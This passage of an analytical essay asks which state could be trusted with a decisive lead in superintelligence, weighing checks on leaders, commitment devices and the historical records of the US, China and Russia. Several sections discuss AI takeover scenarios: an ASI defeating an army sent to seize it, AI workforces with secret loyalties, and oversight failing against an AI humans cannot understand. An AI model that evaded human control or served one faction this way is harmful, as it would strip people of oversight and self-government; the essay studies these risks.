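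One remedy would be to keep any state from getting too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could upset the balance of power and make war more likely. But a balance might not end domination. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt describes two equally matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other by drawing first, and argues that each dominates the other. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that domination is a matter of unequal status, so neither gunslinger is dominated. Even if he is right, a balance between the United States and China would leave Kenya dominated by two powers instead of one, though it might gain some room to bargain.

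In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for an alternative to both a system of armed equals and rule by a single master. He describes "negarchy", a system in which order comes mainly from restraints that the members place on each other, whereas hierarchy creates order by subordinating some to others. According to Inoguchi's (2008) review of the book, Deudney traces security to restraints on violence. Some of these are material, such as a geographical barrier or a lack of advanced weapons. Where these are missing, people have to build political restraints.

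Superintelligence might remove several material restraints at once, because robotic armies would weaken the protection that oceans and reluctant soldiers now provide. By Deudney's reasoning, states would then need new political restraints to replace the material ones.

### Why irreversible acts need prior checks

Many of a democracy's checks work after the fact. A president who starts a disastrous war may lose the next election, and a general who orders a massacre may go to prison. Fear of punishment can also prevent such acts, but only if leaders expect someone to be able to punish them, and a leader with a decisive advantage over every rival might not. Punishment may also do very little to repair the harm. A new government can repeal a tax or bring troops home, but it cannot recall an AI system that has copied itself across the world or bring back a people that the last government destroyed.

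Prior checks include a required second signature, a legislative vote, a court order and a technical lock. Even imperfect checks can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that ten leaders govern a country in turn, and each has a 5 percent chance of attempting a grave and irreversible misuse of AI. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the chance of at least one misuse is about 40 percent. If a prior check stops four attempts in five, the risk falls to 1 percent per term and about 10 percent over ten terms.

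The calculation assumes that one leader's conduct does not affect the next one's and that the check works equally well each term. If one ruler serves all ten terms, the terms may not be independent. If 5 percent is the chance that he is the kind of person who would misuse AI, and his character never changes, the risk over the whole period is only 5 percent. But if the risk arises afresh each term, from crises, illness or the temptations of power, the total risk is the same as with ten rulers.

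A long-serving ruler can also try again. If he makes one attempt in each of his ten terms, he has an 89 percent chance of at least once getting past a check that stops four attempts in five. The check would then cut the overall risk from 5 percent to only about 4.5 percent. If he were removed from office after his first failed attempt, the risk would fall to 1 percent. After-the-fact checks still matter because when a prior check stops an attempt, courts and voters have time to remove the person who made it.

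In the example, a dictator for life is safer than a series of elected leaders only if the chance that he is the dangerous kind is below 40 percent. He can be safer because each election gives a country another chance to choose a dangerous leader, and successors can repair ordinary harms but not irreversible ones. But there is no reason to think that a dictator would be as safe as the average elected leader. People who win unlimited power and hold it for decades are not a random sample of the population, and they have time to replace everyone whose job is to refuse them.

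If a second check of the same quality worked independently, the two together would let through one attempt in 25, and the risk from ten successive leaders would fall to about 2 percent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would stay independent. It considers a superintelligent AI with some authority over people, and finds that checks which usually work separately begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. A state that merely owned a superintelligence would still have human leaders, but its courts and legislature might also fail together if judges and legislators could not understand what the AI was doing for the president.

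### Whether checks at home would survive

Control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could also let someone ignore a democracy's checks. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is the likely result whichever country builds ASI first. Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops it, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the datacentres, the ASI defeats it. If Congress orders the agency to hand over control, the agency can refuse. Liberal democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the ASI allowed it to.

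Amodei's worry about armies that need few people applies to the rest of the state too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators now depend on civil servants and workers, whom an AI workforce loyal to one person could replace. The AI might also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. In an interview with Gultasli, the AI researcher Tom Davidson adds that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break.

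A reader of the forum essay replied that a messy struggle for power is more likely. Dozens of organisations in rival countries are developing advanced AI, so one person may never gain sole control. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not establish stable governments there. People inside the organisation that controlled the ASI might leak its plans, sabotage them or change sides. Datacentres would also still need energy and workers from the surrounding country.

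These replies are persuasive for an early period when AI is very capable but still needs many people to run it. They are weaker for the later period that Forethought describes, because once machines have replaced most of the staff, few people remain who could change sides. The disagreement is largely about how capable AI becomes, and how quickly. If democratic checks weaken as AI replaces people, any advantage that American institutions have over Chinese ones would shrink when the world most needed it.

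The essay describes two possible ways out. AI might improve slowly, with control spread widely at every stage, so that no new system could overpower all the older ones. Or the ASI might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's rights. The second would build a prior check into the machine, but its designers would have to make the AI resist later changes to these values. They could not then correct a mistake, and they might lock in today's form of government when a better one was possible.

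### Whether a state can bind itself

A state might try to solve the problem by binding itself before it gained the advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The aim is to protect Americans from the kind of preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. Fear of trampling could provoke such an attack even if a decisive advantage was never technically possible.

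To be reassured, Chinese and Russian leaders would need a promise they had reason to believe. Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles. The "power shift" problem is that America's situation after gaining the advantage would be very different from today's. A country's good behaviour while it has strong rivals reveals little about what it would do without them, and a penalty that seems large now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The "type shift" problem is that leaders and their aims change, and the prospect of unlimited power might itself change them.

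Patell and Guest offer a simple model of type shift. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage, *c* its rival's loss from a preventive war, and *V* the rival's loss if the state tramples it. The rival can expect to lose *p* × *V* if it waits and *c* if it attacks, so it waits only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If trampling would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks once it puts *p* above 10 percent. In the example of ten successive leaders, the risk is 40 percent without a prior check and just under 10 percent with one, so the rival would wait only if the check existed.

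States often show that they mean what they say by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
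| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Placing assets with a third party |

A state does little to show restraint by making sacrifices, whether up front (sunk costs) or in instalments. Suppose that world domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 20 in a preventive war. The restrained state would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive state would give up as much as 120, because it would also gain the chance to dominate everyone. An aggressive state would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so such a sacrifice doesn't help a rival tell which kind of state it faces.

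A penalty only for breaking a promise can work better. If the penalty is at least 100, even the aggressive state has no reason to break its promise, and the rival no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces. But such a large penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and other governments might have lost the power to punish anyone.

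Patell and Guest therefore consider placing assets in escrow, giving them to a third party that returns them only if the state keeps its promise. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. If the assets were due to be returned eventually, the United States could wait until it had them back before attacking. It might also take them by force, though it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. Ordinary wealth might matter too little to a country with powerful AI, so Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful.

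A more ambitious approach, called a "foreclosure guarantee", would remove the option of trampling altogether. Developers might build AI that lacked the abilities needed to trample others, or that refused to use them even when its operators asked. Engineers might also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These ideas come closest to what Pettit asks for, because they would not depend on the leader's goodwill.

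They are also the hardest to achieve. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would need proof that the known AI systems were safe and that no secret datacentre held others. An apparently harmless AI might invent a technology that its owners could use to dominate others, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Someone might trick an active shield into registering a false attack or missing a real one. Patell and Guest think that a weapon that merely shuts down outside a permitted area would be easier to agree on, because it only has to detect its own location.

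The more ordinary proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. A law giving Congress that control would need careful wording, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Such an attack could have fallen outside a 2014 war powers bill, never passed by Congress, which covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

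Patell and Guest conclude that commitment would be very difficult if rivals were certain of an American advantage and of America's wish to exploit it. Real governments would be less certain. For example, if Chinese leaders saw even chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would then get it, and that it would then trample them, the combined risk would be 12.5 percent, above the 10 percent limit in the earlier example. If American restraint cut the last of these chances to one in four, the combined risk would fall to about 6 percent, and war would no longer seem worthwhile. The commitment might also only need to last until China caught up.

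This is a good reason to try, but it sets a lower standard than the fourth answer. China may be content with a risk just small enough to make war a bad choice. Countries too weak to threaten a preventive war would not have this bargaining power, and Washington would have less reason to reassure them. A Chinese government that had the lead would face the same problems. Patell and Guest leave it to future research to adapt their proposals to other countries.

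### Objections

Checks on power come in degrees, as republicans agree domination does, so the fourth answer still requires a comparison between states. If American leaders faced a check that stopped four in five attempts to misuse AI and Chinese leaders faced one that stopped two in five, an American lead would be safer, other things being equal, even if neither check was good enough. But the comparison is between the prior checks on the few people who would control AI in each state. A free press and fair elections therefore count for less than they would in a general ranking of governments, and a rule that could stop an attack on foreigners counts for more.

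A check can also block action that a country needs to take. Suppose that in the example, each leader also has a 10 percent chance of facing an emergency that only a quick use of AI could prevent from becoming a catastrophe. If the check wrongly blocks one such response in ten, the total risk of disaster over ten terms is about 18 percent, compared with 40 percent without a check. If it blocks half of them, the risk is about 46 percent, and the country would be safer without the check. A sensible design would require several people's consent to attack or coerce another country, but let one person order a shutdown or an urgent defence. There would still be disputes over which actions count as defence, because governments often describe their attacks that way.

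The lack of any authority above states is a harder problem. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Deudney's idea of mutual restraint is a partial answer, because states can hold one another's assets or inspect one another's datacentres without obeying a world government. But these restraints would have to be in place before one state could overpower the rest. Inoguchi complains that Deudney never makes clear how the world would reach a global government without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy, the dangers his theory is meant to prevent. If there is no such path, the fourth answer may be right about the danger but offer no way to avoid it.

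Finally, a dominant state that mostly behaves well might do less harm than several rival states. Supporters of this view can point to the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 and to the dangers of a race between rivals. Philosophers in the republican tradition also accept that freedom from domination is one good among several. Children depend heavily on their parents' goodwill, and hardly anyone wants to abolish the family for that reason. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this does not show that parents' unchecked power is good. Laws that gave children rights reduced that power and made family life better.

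The same reply applies to a hegemon. A dominant state could end the race and keep the peace while others held a veto over its most dangerous acts, so those benefits don't justify leaving its leaders unchecked. The reply fails only if the world has no time to arrange a veto. In that case, someone who put the risk of catastrophe from rivalry at 50 percent should prefer even the ten unchecked leaders in the example, who carry a 40 percent risk, but would still have good reason to seek the check that lowers that risk to 10 percent.

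## The record of war, interference and repression

What a state's leaders have done with the power they already had is some evidence of how much the world should fear that state with overwhelming AI. By most counts, the United States has used force abroad more often since 1945 than China or Russia. *Deciding to Intervene* (Mullenbach and Matthews, 2008) calls it "the most prolific intervener in the international system" in that period. It has also been the world's strongest state throughout, so its record reflects what its leaders were able to do as well as what they wanted to do.

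### Counting military interventions

The Military Intervention Project at Tufts University has the longest list of American military interventions. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) describes 392 from 1776 to 2019, about twice as many as in the leading older dataset. Half took place after 1950 and more than a quarter after the Cold War. The United States has averaged over three interventions a year since 1991, compared with 1.6 a year over its whole history.

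An intervention on this list can be a threat, a display of force, a humanitarian mission or a full invasion. A warship sent to intimidate a government counts as one case, and so does the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. The total is therefore good evidence of how readily American presidents use the armed forces, but not of how much harm the interventions did. It also cannot show that the United States is unusual, because the project covers no other country. Showing that would require counting Chinese and Russian interventions by the same rule.

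A few datasets cover several countries. The Military Interventions by Powerful States dataset, described in UNC's *Strategies and Tactics in Armed Conflict*, covers American, British, Chinese, French and Russian uses of force from 1946 to 2003. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2016) cites this research for a figure of 53 American and Soviet or Russian interventions with at least 500 soldiers. Kansas State University's *International Military Intervention* dataset covers every state up to 2005.

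Researchers at RAND first counted American interventions, and slides from NSI (2019) present their results. In *Anticipating Adversary Military Interventions*, Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues (2021) then used a similar rule to count interventions by 13 American adversaries, including the Soviet Union, Russia and China. A ground deployment counts if it amounts to at least 100 soldiers for a year, or 1,200 for a month, and the troops do more than live at a foreign base. Naval and air deployments must be large or involve real combat.

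| Source | States | Years | Smallest event that counts | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kushi and Toft | United States | 1776–2019 | A threat or display of force | 392 |
| NSI | United States | 1898–2016 | About 100 soldiers for a year | 145 |
| Kavanagh and colleagues | 13 American adversaries | 1946–2018 | About 100 soldiers for a year | 165 |
| Levin | United States and Soviet Union or Russia | 1946–2000 | 500 soldiers | 53 |
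| Kansas State University | All states | 1946–2005 | Regular troops entering another country in a dispute | 1,116 |

These totals are a poor basis for ranking countries because they cover different years and follow different rules, but RAND's two counts allow a rough comparison. The United States averaged 1.2 interventions a year from 1898 to 2016. *Russia's Military Interventions* (Charap, Geist and colleagues, 2021) counts 25 Russian interventions since 1991, a little under one a year and more than any other competitor of the United States. The American average was probably higher in recent decades. Even so, the gap is smaller than the figure of 392 suggests, and Russia has a far smaller economy.

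RAND's rule also leaves out mercenaries, proxy forces and intelligence services. Kavanagh and colleagues point out that Russia and Iran have relied heavily on such forces, so the rule makes them look more restrained than they were. It would also exclude the CIA's secret wars.

The timing of American interventions may matter more for AI than their number. Kushi and Toft found that American interventions increased after 1991, when the United States had no rival of similar strength, whereas a country that fought only when it felt threatened should have fought less. This fits Waltz's view that a state without serious rivals follows its internal impulses. Whoever held a decisive lead in AI might do the same. American leaders gave humanitarian reasons for several of these later interventions, including those in Somalia, Bosnia, Kosovo and Libya. Kushi and Toft cite research showing that such missions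 typically failed to achieve their humanitarian and democratic aims, so good intentions would offer only limited reassurance.

### Elections and covert regime change

States can also interfere without sending troops. Levin found 81 American and 36 Soviet or Russian attempts to swing a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. Together they affected about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections for national leadership held in those years. Levin counted only deliberate attempts to help or hurt one side that carried a significant cost or risk, such as secretly funding a party or threatening to cut aid if the wrong candidate won. The count excludes praising a candidate or sending neutral election monitors.

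Some of the methods were crude. In the Philippines in 1953, American operatives drugged a candidate just before a major press conference. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's late-2025 interview *Inside Jobs*, Levin describes how the CIA helped Guyana's leader register tens of thousands of fake overseas voters in 1968, some of whom were reportedly horses.

Levin estimates that outside help raises the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average. A swing of that size from the winner to the loser would have reversed seven of the 14 American presidential elections from 1960 onwards.

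The United States intervened most often in two democracies, Italy (eight times) and Japan (five times), although both were its allies for most of the period. Nearly two-thirds of all American and Soviet or Russian interventions took place in full democracies. The democratic peace would therefore not stop a dominant United States from trying to choose Japan's government.

Levin found only seven elections in which the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia backed opposing sides. Most such operations therefore had no rival operation to counter, though officials often defend them by saying that the other side was doing the same. The Cold War still influenced which foreign parties each government considered dangerous, and officials sometimes misjudged what their rival was planning.

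There are reasons not to read too much into the difference between 81 and 36. Moscow had no need to influence elections in Poland or East Germany while it kept communist governments in power there without competitive elections. American records are also unusually open, whereas for Soviet operations Levin relied heavily on notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, smuggled to the West.

Levin left China out of his database because he had no comparable source for it, so its absence doesn't show that it never interfered in foreign elections. He mentions in WXXI News' *Database Tracks History Of U.S. Meddling In Foreign Elections* that China has done so too.

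Levin's *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (2025) extends the data to 2014 and increases the number of cases by 37.4 percent, which implies a total of about 161, or one election in eight. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024) gives a total of more than 180, perhaps because it includes other cases Levin has identified.

Russia and the United States have both kept interfering in other countries' politics since 2014. Way and Casey (2018) report that Russia began targeting established Western democracies in 2015, including the United States, Germany, France and Britain, and that it probably sponsored a failed coup in Montenegro in 2016. In October 2025 President Trump threatened to withhold a $20 billion aid package from Argentina if Javier Milei's party lost the legislative elections. Levin considers the size of that offer unusual but not the method, because more than 30 percent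 of election interventions since the Cold War have involved explicit threats or promises.

Levin's figures also leave out coups, such as those the United States organised in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. About four in ten of the covert attempts succeeded. The covert attempts include operations to influence elections, so adding her total to Levin's would count some events twice.

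O'Rourke's count also covers only the United States. The Soviet Union used its army to replace the governments of Hungary in 1956 and Afghanistan in 1979, and it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to end the reforms there.

### Wright's case against the United States

Robert Wright bases his case on international law. The United Nations Charter forbids a state to use force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. In his newsletter, Nonzero, Wright lists American actions since 1979 that he considers breaches of this rule. They include the invasions of Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003, and the bombing of Serbia in 1999. He also includes a 2020 air strike in Iraq that killed ten people, among them Iran's top military commander.

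In Trump's second term, the United States attacked Iran from the air in June 2025 and invaded Venezuela in January 2026. Wright was writing in February 2026, as American forces gathered for another attack on Iran, which began at the end of the month.

Wright leaves off his list cases he considers only arguably illegal, such as Barack Obama's decision to send troops to Syria. He also leaves out the 2011 campaign in Libya, which the Security Council had authorised to protect civilians but became a war to remove the government. He mentions economic pressure, including the blockade of Cuba, separately.

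By his account, China last attacked another sovereign country in 1979, when its troops entered Vietnam and left after a month, so he doubts that Chinese dominance would do more damage.

American governments offered legal justifications for most of these attacks, but many other governments have shared Wright's reading of the law. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly condemned the invasions of Grenada and Panama.

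But a breach of the Charter is an imperfect measure of danger. The bombing of Serbia was illegal by this test, yet its aim was to stop Serbian attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, and Russia or China could have vetoed any Security Council resolution to authorise it. The measure could also miss a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the war that people most fear from China, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a sovereign state and Beijing would describe the invasion as a domestic matter.

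Wright's essay also compares only the United States and China. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and fuelled an insurgency in eastern Ukraine. In 2015 it sent its air force to Syria to save Bashar al-Assad's government, and its bombing killed thousands of civilians. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started the largest war in Europe since 1945. Iraq is the only American war on Wright's list that killed a comparable number of people.

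Russia also tried to keep what it conquered, declaring four more Ukrainian regions part of its territory. The United States has not annexed another country's land by force since 1945, although Trump has repeatedly threatened to take Greenland.

American and Russian interventions also differ in where they happen. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), only 13 percent of the American cases in the Tufts data took place in Europe and Central Asia. Russia mostly fights near its own borders. Charap and colleagues found that Syria was its only combat intervention outside the former Soviet Union, and that its forces still had serious trouble supplying operations further away.

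Researchers concluded in 2021 that Moscow would not hesitate to use force in its neighbourhood if it feared a rapid loss of influence there, and Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later. The United States is therefore not uniquely aggressive, but it is the only one of the three that regularly attacks countries all over the world.

### China's wars and border settlements

Some opponents of the AI race defend China more strongly than Wright does. They argue that China has never attacked a country it does not border, never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, and never made a habit of crusading overseas for its beliefs. If they are right, the fear that a Chinese superintelligence would conquer the West has little basis in Chinese history.

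The claim about borders is wrong for imperial China. In 1411 troops under the Ming admiral Zheng He captured a ruler in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and took him back to China. The earlier Yuan dynasty sent fleets against Japan and Java, though its rulers were Mongols. Even if the claim were true, it would be only limited reassurance, because a state can build an empire by attacking one neighbour after another. The Qing dynasty conquered what is now Xinjiang in the 1750s and destroyed most of the Dzungar people who lived there.

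The People's Republic of China has fought often, but only near its borders. In 1950 it sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers into Korea against an American-led UN force that was approaching the Chinese border. Its army entered Tibet the same year and crushed an uprising there in 1959. In 1962 it attacked Indian positions along a disputed border, won within a month and withdrew from much of the land it had taken. It seized islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and invaded reunified Vietnam in 1979.

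In 1988 Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef, which both countries claimed. Wright's statement that China has attacked no sovereign nation since 1979 is true only if a battle over a disputed reef does not count as such an attack.

The claim about covert action is false. Under Mao, China armed and trained communist rebels trying to overthrow the governments of Burma, Thailand and Malaya, among others. In 1968 a Chinese-backed force crossed from China into Burma and held territory there for about two decades. China largely gave up this policy after Mao's death.

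Kissinger's description of China as having no wish to convert others therefore fits the country since the late 1970s much better than the China he first visited in 1971. Beliefs about how other countries should be governed can change within a few years of a new leader taking power.

China's border settlements are better evidence of restraint. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that China offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes after 1949, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. It used force in six. An expansionist state of China's size could have demanded more from weak neighbours such as Nepal or Mongolia.

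Fravel's explanation is less reassuring than the numbers. He argues that Chinese leaders compromised mainly when they faced trouble at home, such as the revolt in Tibet, and needed their neighbours' help to contain it. If he is right, a government that could use AI to suppress revolts without that help would have less reason to compromise.

The settlements Fravel describes also leave out the places where the risk of war is now greatest. China has never offered to compromise over Taiwan. It shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in the 1950s, fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and has held large exercises around the island since 2022. China's main border dispute with India is also unsettled, and a clash on that border in 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers.

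Even so, China has fought far less over the past four decades than the United States or Russia. Heath, Curriden and colleagues (2021) found in *China's Military Interventions* that its recent deployments abroad, including anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden and UN peacekeeping, were small and did not involve war. The researchers expected this pattern to last at least another five years, and so far it has. They also noted that China was still preparing for a possible war over Taiwan.

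### How much a quiet record proves

Heath and colleagues give one reason for caution about the earlier record, which is that China fought near its borders during the Cold War partly because it lacked the means to fight anywhere else. A weak state may behave in much the same way whether its leaders are peaceful or ambitious, so its behaviour is weak evidence of their intentions.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a state is peaceful or that only weakness holds it back. A peaceful state has a 90 percent chance of going several decades without attacking anyone, and a weak but ambitious one has an 80 percent chance. If the state stays quiet, the probability that it is peaceful becomes:

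0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53 percent.

The quiet decades have barely changed the observer's mind. Now suppose the state grows strong, so that an ambitious government would stay quiet only 40 percent of the time. If the observer starts again from even odds, another quiet period raises the probability of peaceful intent to 0.45 / 0.65, or about 69 percent. Counting both periods raises it to about 72 percent, so almost all of the increase comes from the period when the state was strong.

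An attack during those years would change the estimate much more. A peaceful state would have a 10 percent chance of attacking and an ambitious one a 60 percent chance, so a single attack would cut the probability that the state is peaceful from 50 percent to about 14 percent.

China now has the world's second-largest economy and more warships than the United States, so its recent restraint deserves more weight than its restraint in 1985, when it was weaker. But an attack on Taiwan could still bring in American forces, and decades of peace and trade have made China rich. An ambitious but patient government might have stayed quiet for those reasons. If the chance that such a government would stay quiet is 80 percent instead of 40, the observer's estimate returns to 53 percent. Superintelligence could remove both reasons by letting China win with few losses and making foreign trade less important.

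A country's quiet record can quickly become out of date. In 1895 the United States was rich but had a tiny army, and to a European it might have seemed to have few ambitions overseas. Within four years it had annexed Hawaii and taken the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam from Spain.

The same reasoning makes the American record since 1945 more informative than the Chinese one, because American leaders could have attacked most countries without much fear of defeat. They often used force, which is strong evidence that they would do so again with a greater advantage. But there is also strong evidence that they would show restraint. The United States did not try to conquer the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons, it gave the Philippines independence in 1946, and it later withdrew its forces from France when the French government asked. The most likely danger from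 a dominant United States is therefore that it would repeatedly interfere in other countries and punish hostile governments, rather than permanently conquer them.

### Repression at home

Wright sets domestic repression aside, but many of those who most fear a Chinese lead give it more weight than conduct abroad. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang detained without trial perhaps a million of the region's about 13 million Uyghurs and other Muslims. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that these detentions and other abuses might amount to crimes against humanity. China described the camps as vocational training centres and said everyone had left them by the end of 2019, but its courts have given many other people in the region long prison sentences.

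In 2020, China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that ended most open opposition there. In 2024, a Hong Kong court sentenced 45 democracy activists to between four and ten years in prison over an unofficial primary election.

Russia locks up fewer people for political reasons but treats dissent just as harshly. OVD-Info, a Russian monitoring group, has counted more than a thousand political prisoners. A law passed in March 2022 lets courts jail people for up to 15 years for spreading what the government calls false information about the army. Alexei Navalny, the best-known opposition leader, died in an Arctic prison in February 2024.

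Critics of the United States point to its prisons, which hold about 1.8 million people, or roughly 540 per 100,000 residents. China reports around 1.7 million sentenced prisoners, or 120 per 100,000, but this leaves out people awaiting trial and those in Xinjiang's camps. Adding 650,000 for pretrial detention and a million for the camps would raise China's rate to about 240, still less than half the American rate.

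But prison populations are a poor measure of political repression. American courts convicted most of these prisoners of ordinary crimes such as violence, theft or drug offences. The system can be cruel, and it imprisons Black Americans at about five times the rate of white Americans, but newspapers and politicians are free to criticise it. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained people for praying, travelling abroad or having relatives overseas. If the estimate of a million is right, they held about one in 13 of the region's Muslims, about 14 times the American imprisonment rate.

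A government usually has far more power over its own people than over foreigners. If a decisive lead in superintelligence gave it the same power over both, its treatment of people at home, such as Uyghurs in China or dissidents in Russia, might be a better guide to how it would treat foreigners than its past foreign policy, which it made while other states could resist. On this view, China's repression at home, where nobody could stop it, matters more than its quiet record abroad.

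The opposing view is that governments treat their own territory differently from other countries. Chinese leaders fear that Xinjiang might break away, but they have shown little interest in running re-education camps abroad. A Brazilian who remembers that the United States backed the 1964 coup there might reasonably see Washington as the greater threat. But this argument gives little reassurance to people in Taiwan, which Beijing already considers its territory. It also assumes that China's leaders would keep their present aims if they gained the power to pursue larger ones.

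A closer comparison is how the United States treats foreigners whom it completely controls. Since 2002 it has held about 780 men at Guantánamo Bay and never charged most of them with a crime. In March 2025 it sent more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador without giving them a proper chance to challenge the accusations against them. China has detained far more people in Xinjiang, and American courts eventually gave some of the detainees a way to contest their treatment. But both cases suggest that American legal protections are weakest for noncitizens, and most of the world would be in that position if the United States gained a decisive lead in AI.

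## The record with nuclear, biological and space weapons

Nuclear, biological and space weapons can do damage that lasts for decades or can't be reversed, so how the three governments have handled them is the closest historical test of how they would handle superintelligence. It also matters why a government held back. A leader's conscience, pressure from a legislature, fear of retaliation and a treaty with inspections can all produce restraint, but a decisive lead in AI could remove the fear of retaliation.

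### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. The bombs it dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year, most of them civilians. Historians still disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered soon without the bombings.

Very few people had any say in the decision to use the bomb. Congress as a whole did not know that it existed. The one prior check was a 1943 agreement in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb on anyone without each other's consent, but Britain consented in July 1945 with little debate. A military order of 25 July then let the air force drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so President Harry Truman did not have to approve the attack on Nagasaki separately.

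The day after that attack, Truman forbade dropping another atomic bomb without his express permission. According to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. This restraint was Truman's own choice, and American presidents still have sole authority to order a nuclear launch.

Hiroshima is weak evidence that the United States was more ruthless than other powers, because no other country has had a nuclear monopoly while at war. Stalin would very likely have used the bomb in the same position. Later wars allow a fairer comparison. The United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and China in its 1979 invasion of Vietnam all fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons, failed to win clearly, and still did not use their own.

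Russia has also refrained from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine so far, but it has repeatedly threatened to use them. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that the nuclear doctrine Russia issued in November 2024 appears to widen the range of situations in which it could do so.

### The American monopoly

During its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, the United States may have chosen restraint towards the Soviet Union, or its arsenal may have been too small for anything else. The table gives the number of warheads in selected years. The American figures up to 1950 come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and the rest come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

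| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 |

Even these early figures may be too high. The American government later declassified figures of about 50 bombs for 1948 and 170 for 1949. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that no bomb was assembled and ready.

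American planners doubted that they could win a war against the Soviet Union with the atomic bombs they had. A plan from late 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs, more than the United States had, on 70 Soviet cities. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that such an attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee concluded that the attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

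The monopoly was therefore far from a decisive strategic advantage. It did not even deter the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia or Stalin's blockade of Berlin, both in 1948.

The early 1950s are a better test, because the United States then had at least 12 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and its leaders knew that the gap would not last. Some officials wanted to attack first. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

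In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his government had formally rejected preventive war.

These presidents held back partly because they thought a surprise attack was wrong and that Americans would not support it. They also expected the Soviet army to seize Western Europe in response, feared that a few Soviet bombs would get through, and had no idea how to govern a ruined Soviet Union afterwards. Superintelligence might remove all the practical obstacles and leave only the moral and political ones. The record shows that those influenced two American presidents, but not that they would have been enough alone.

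### The Baruch Plan

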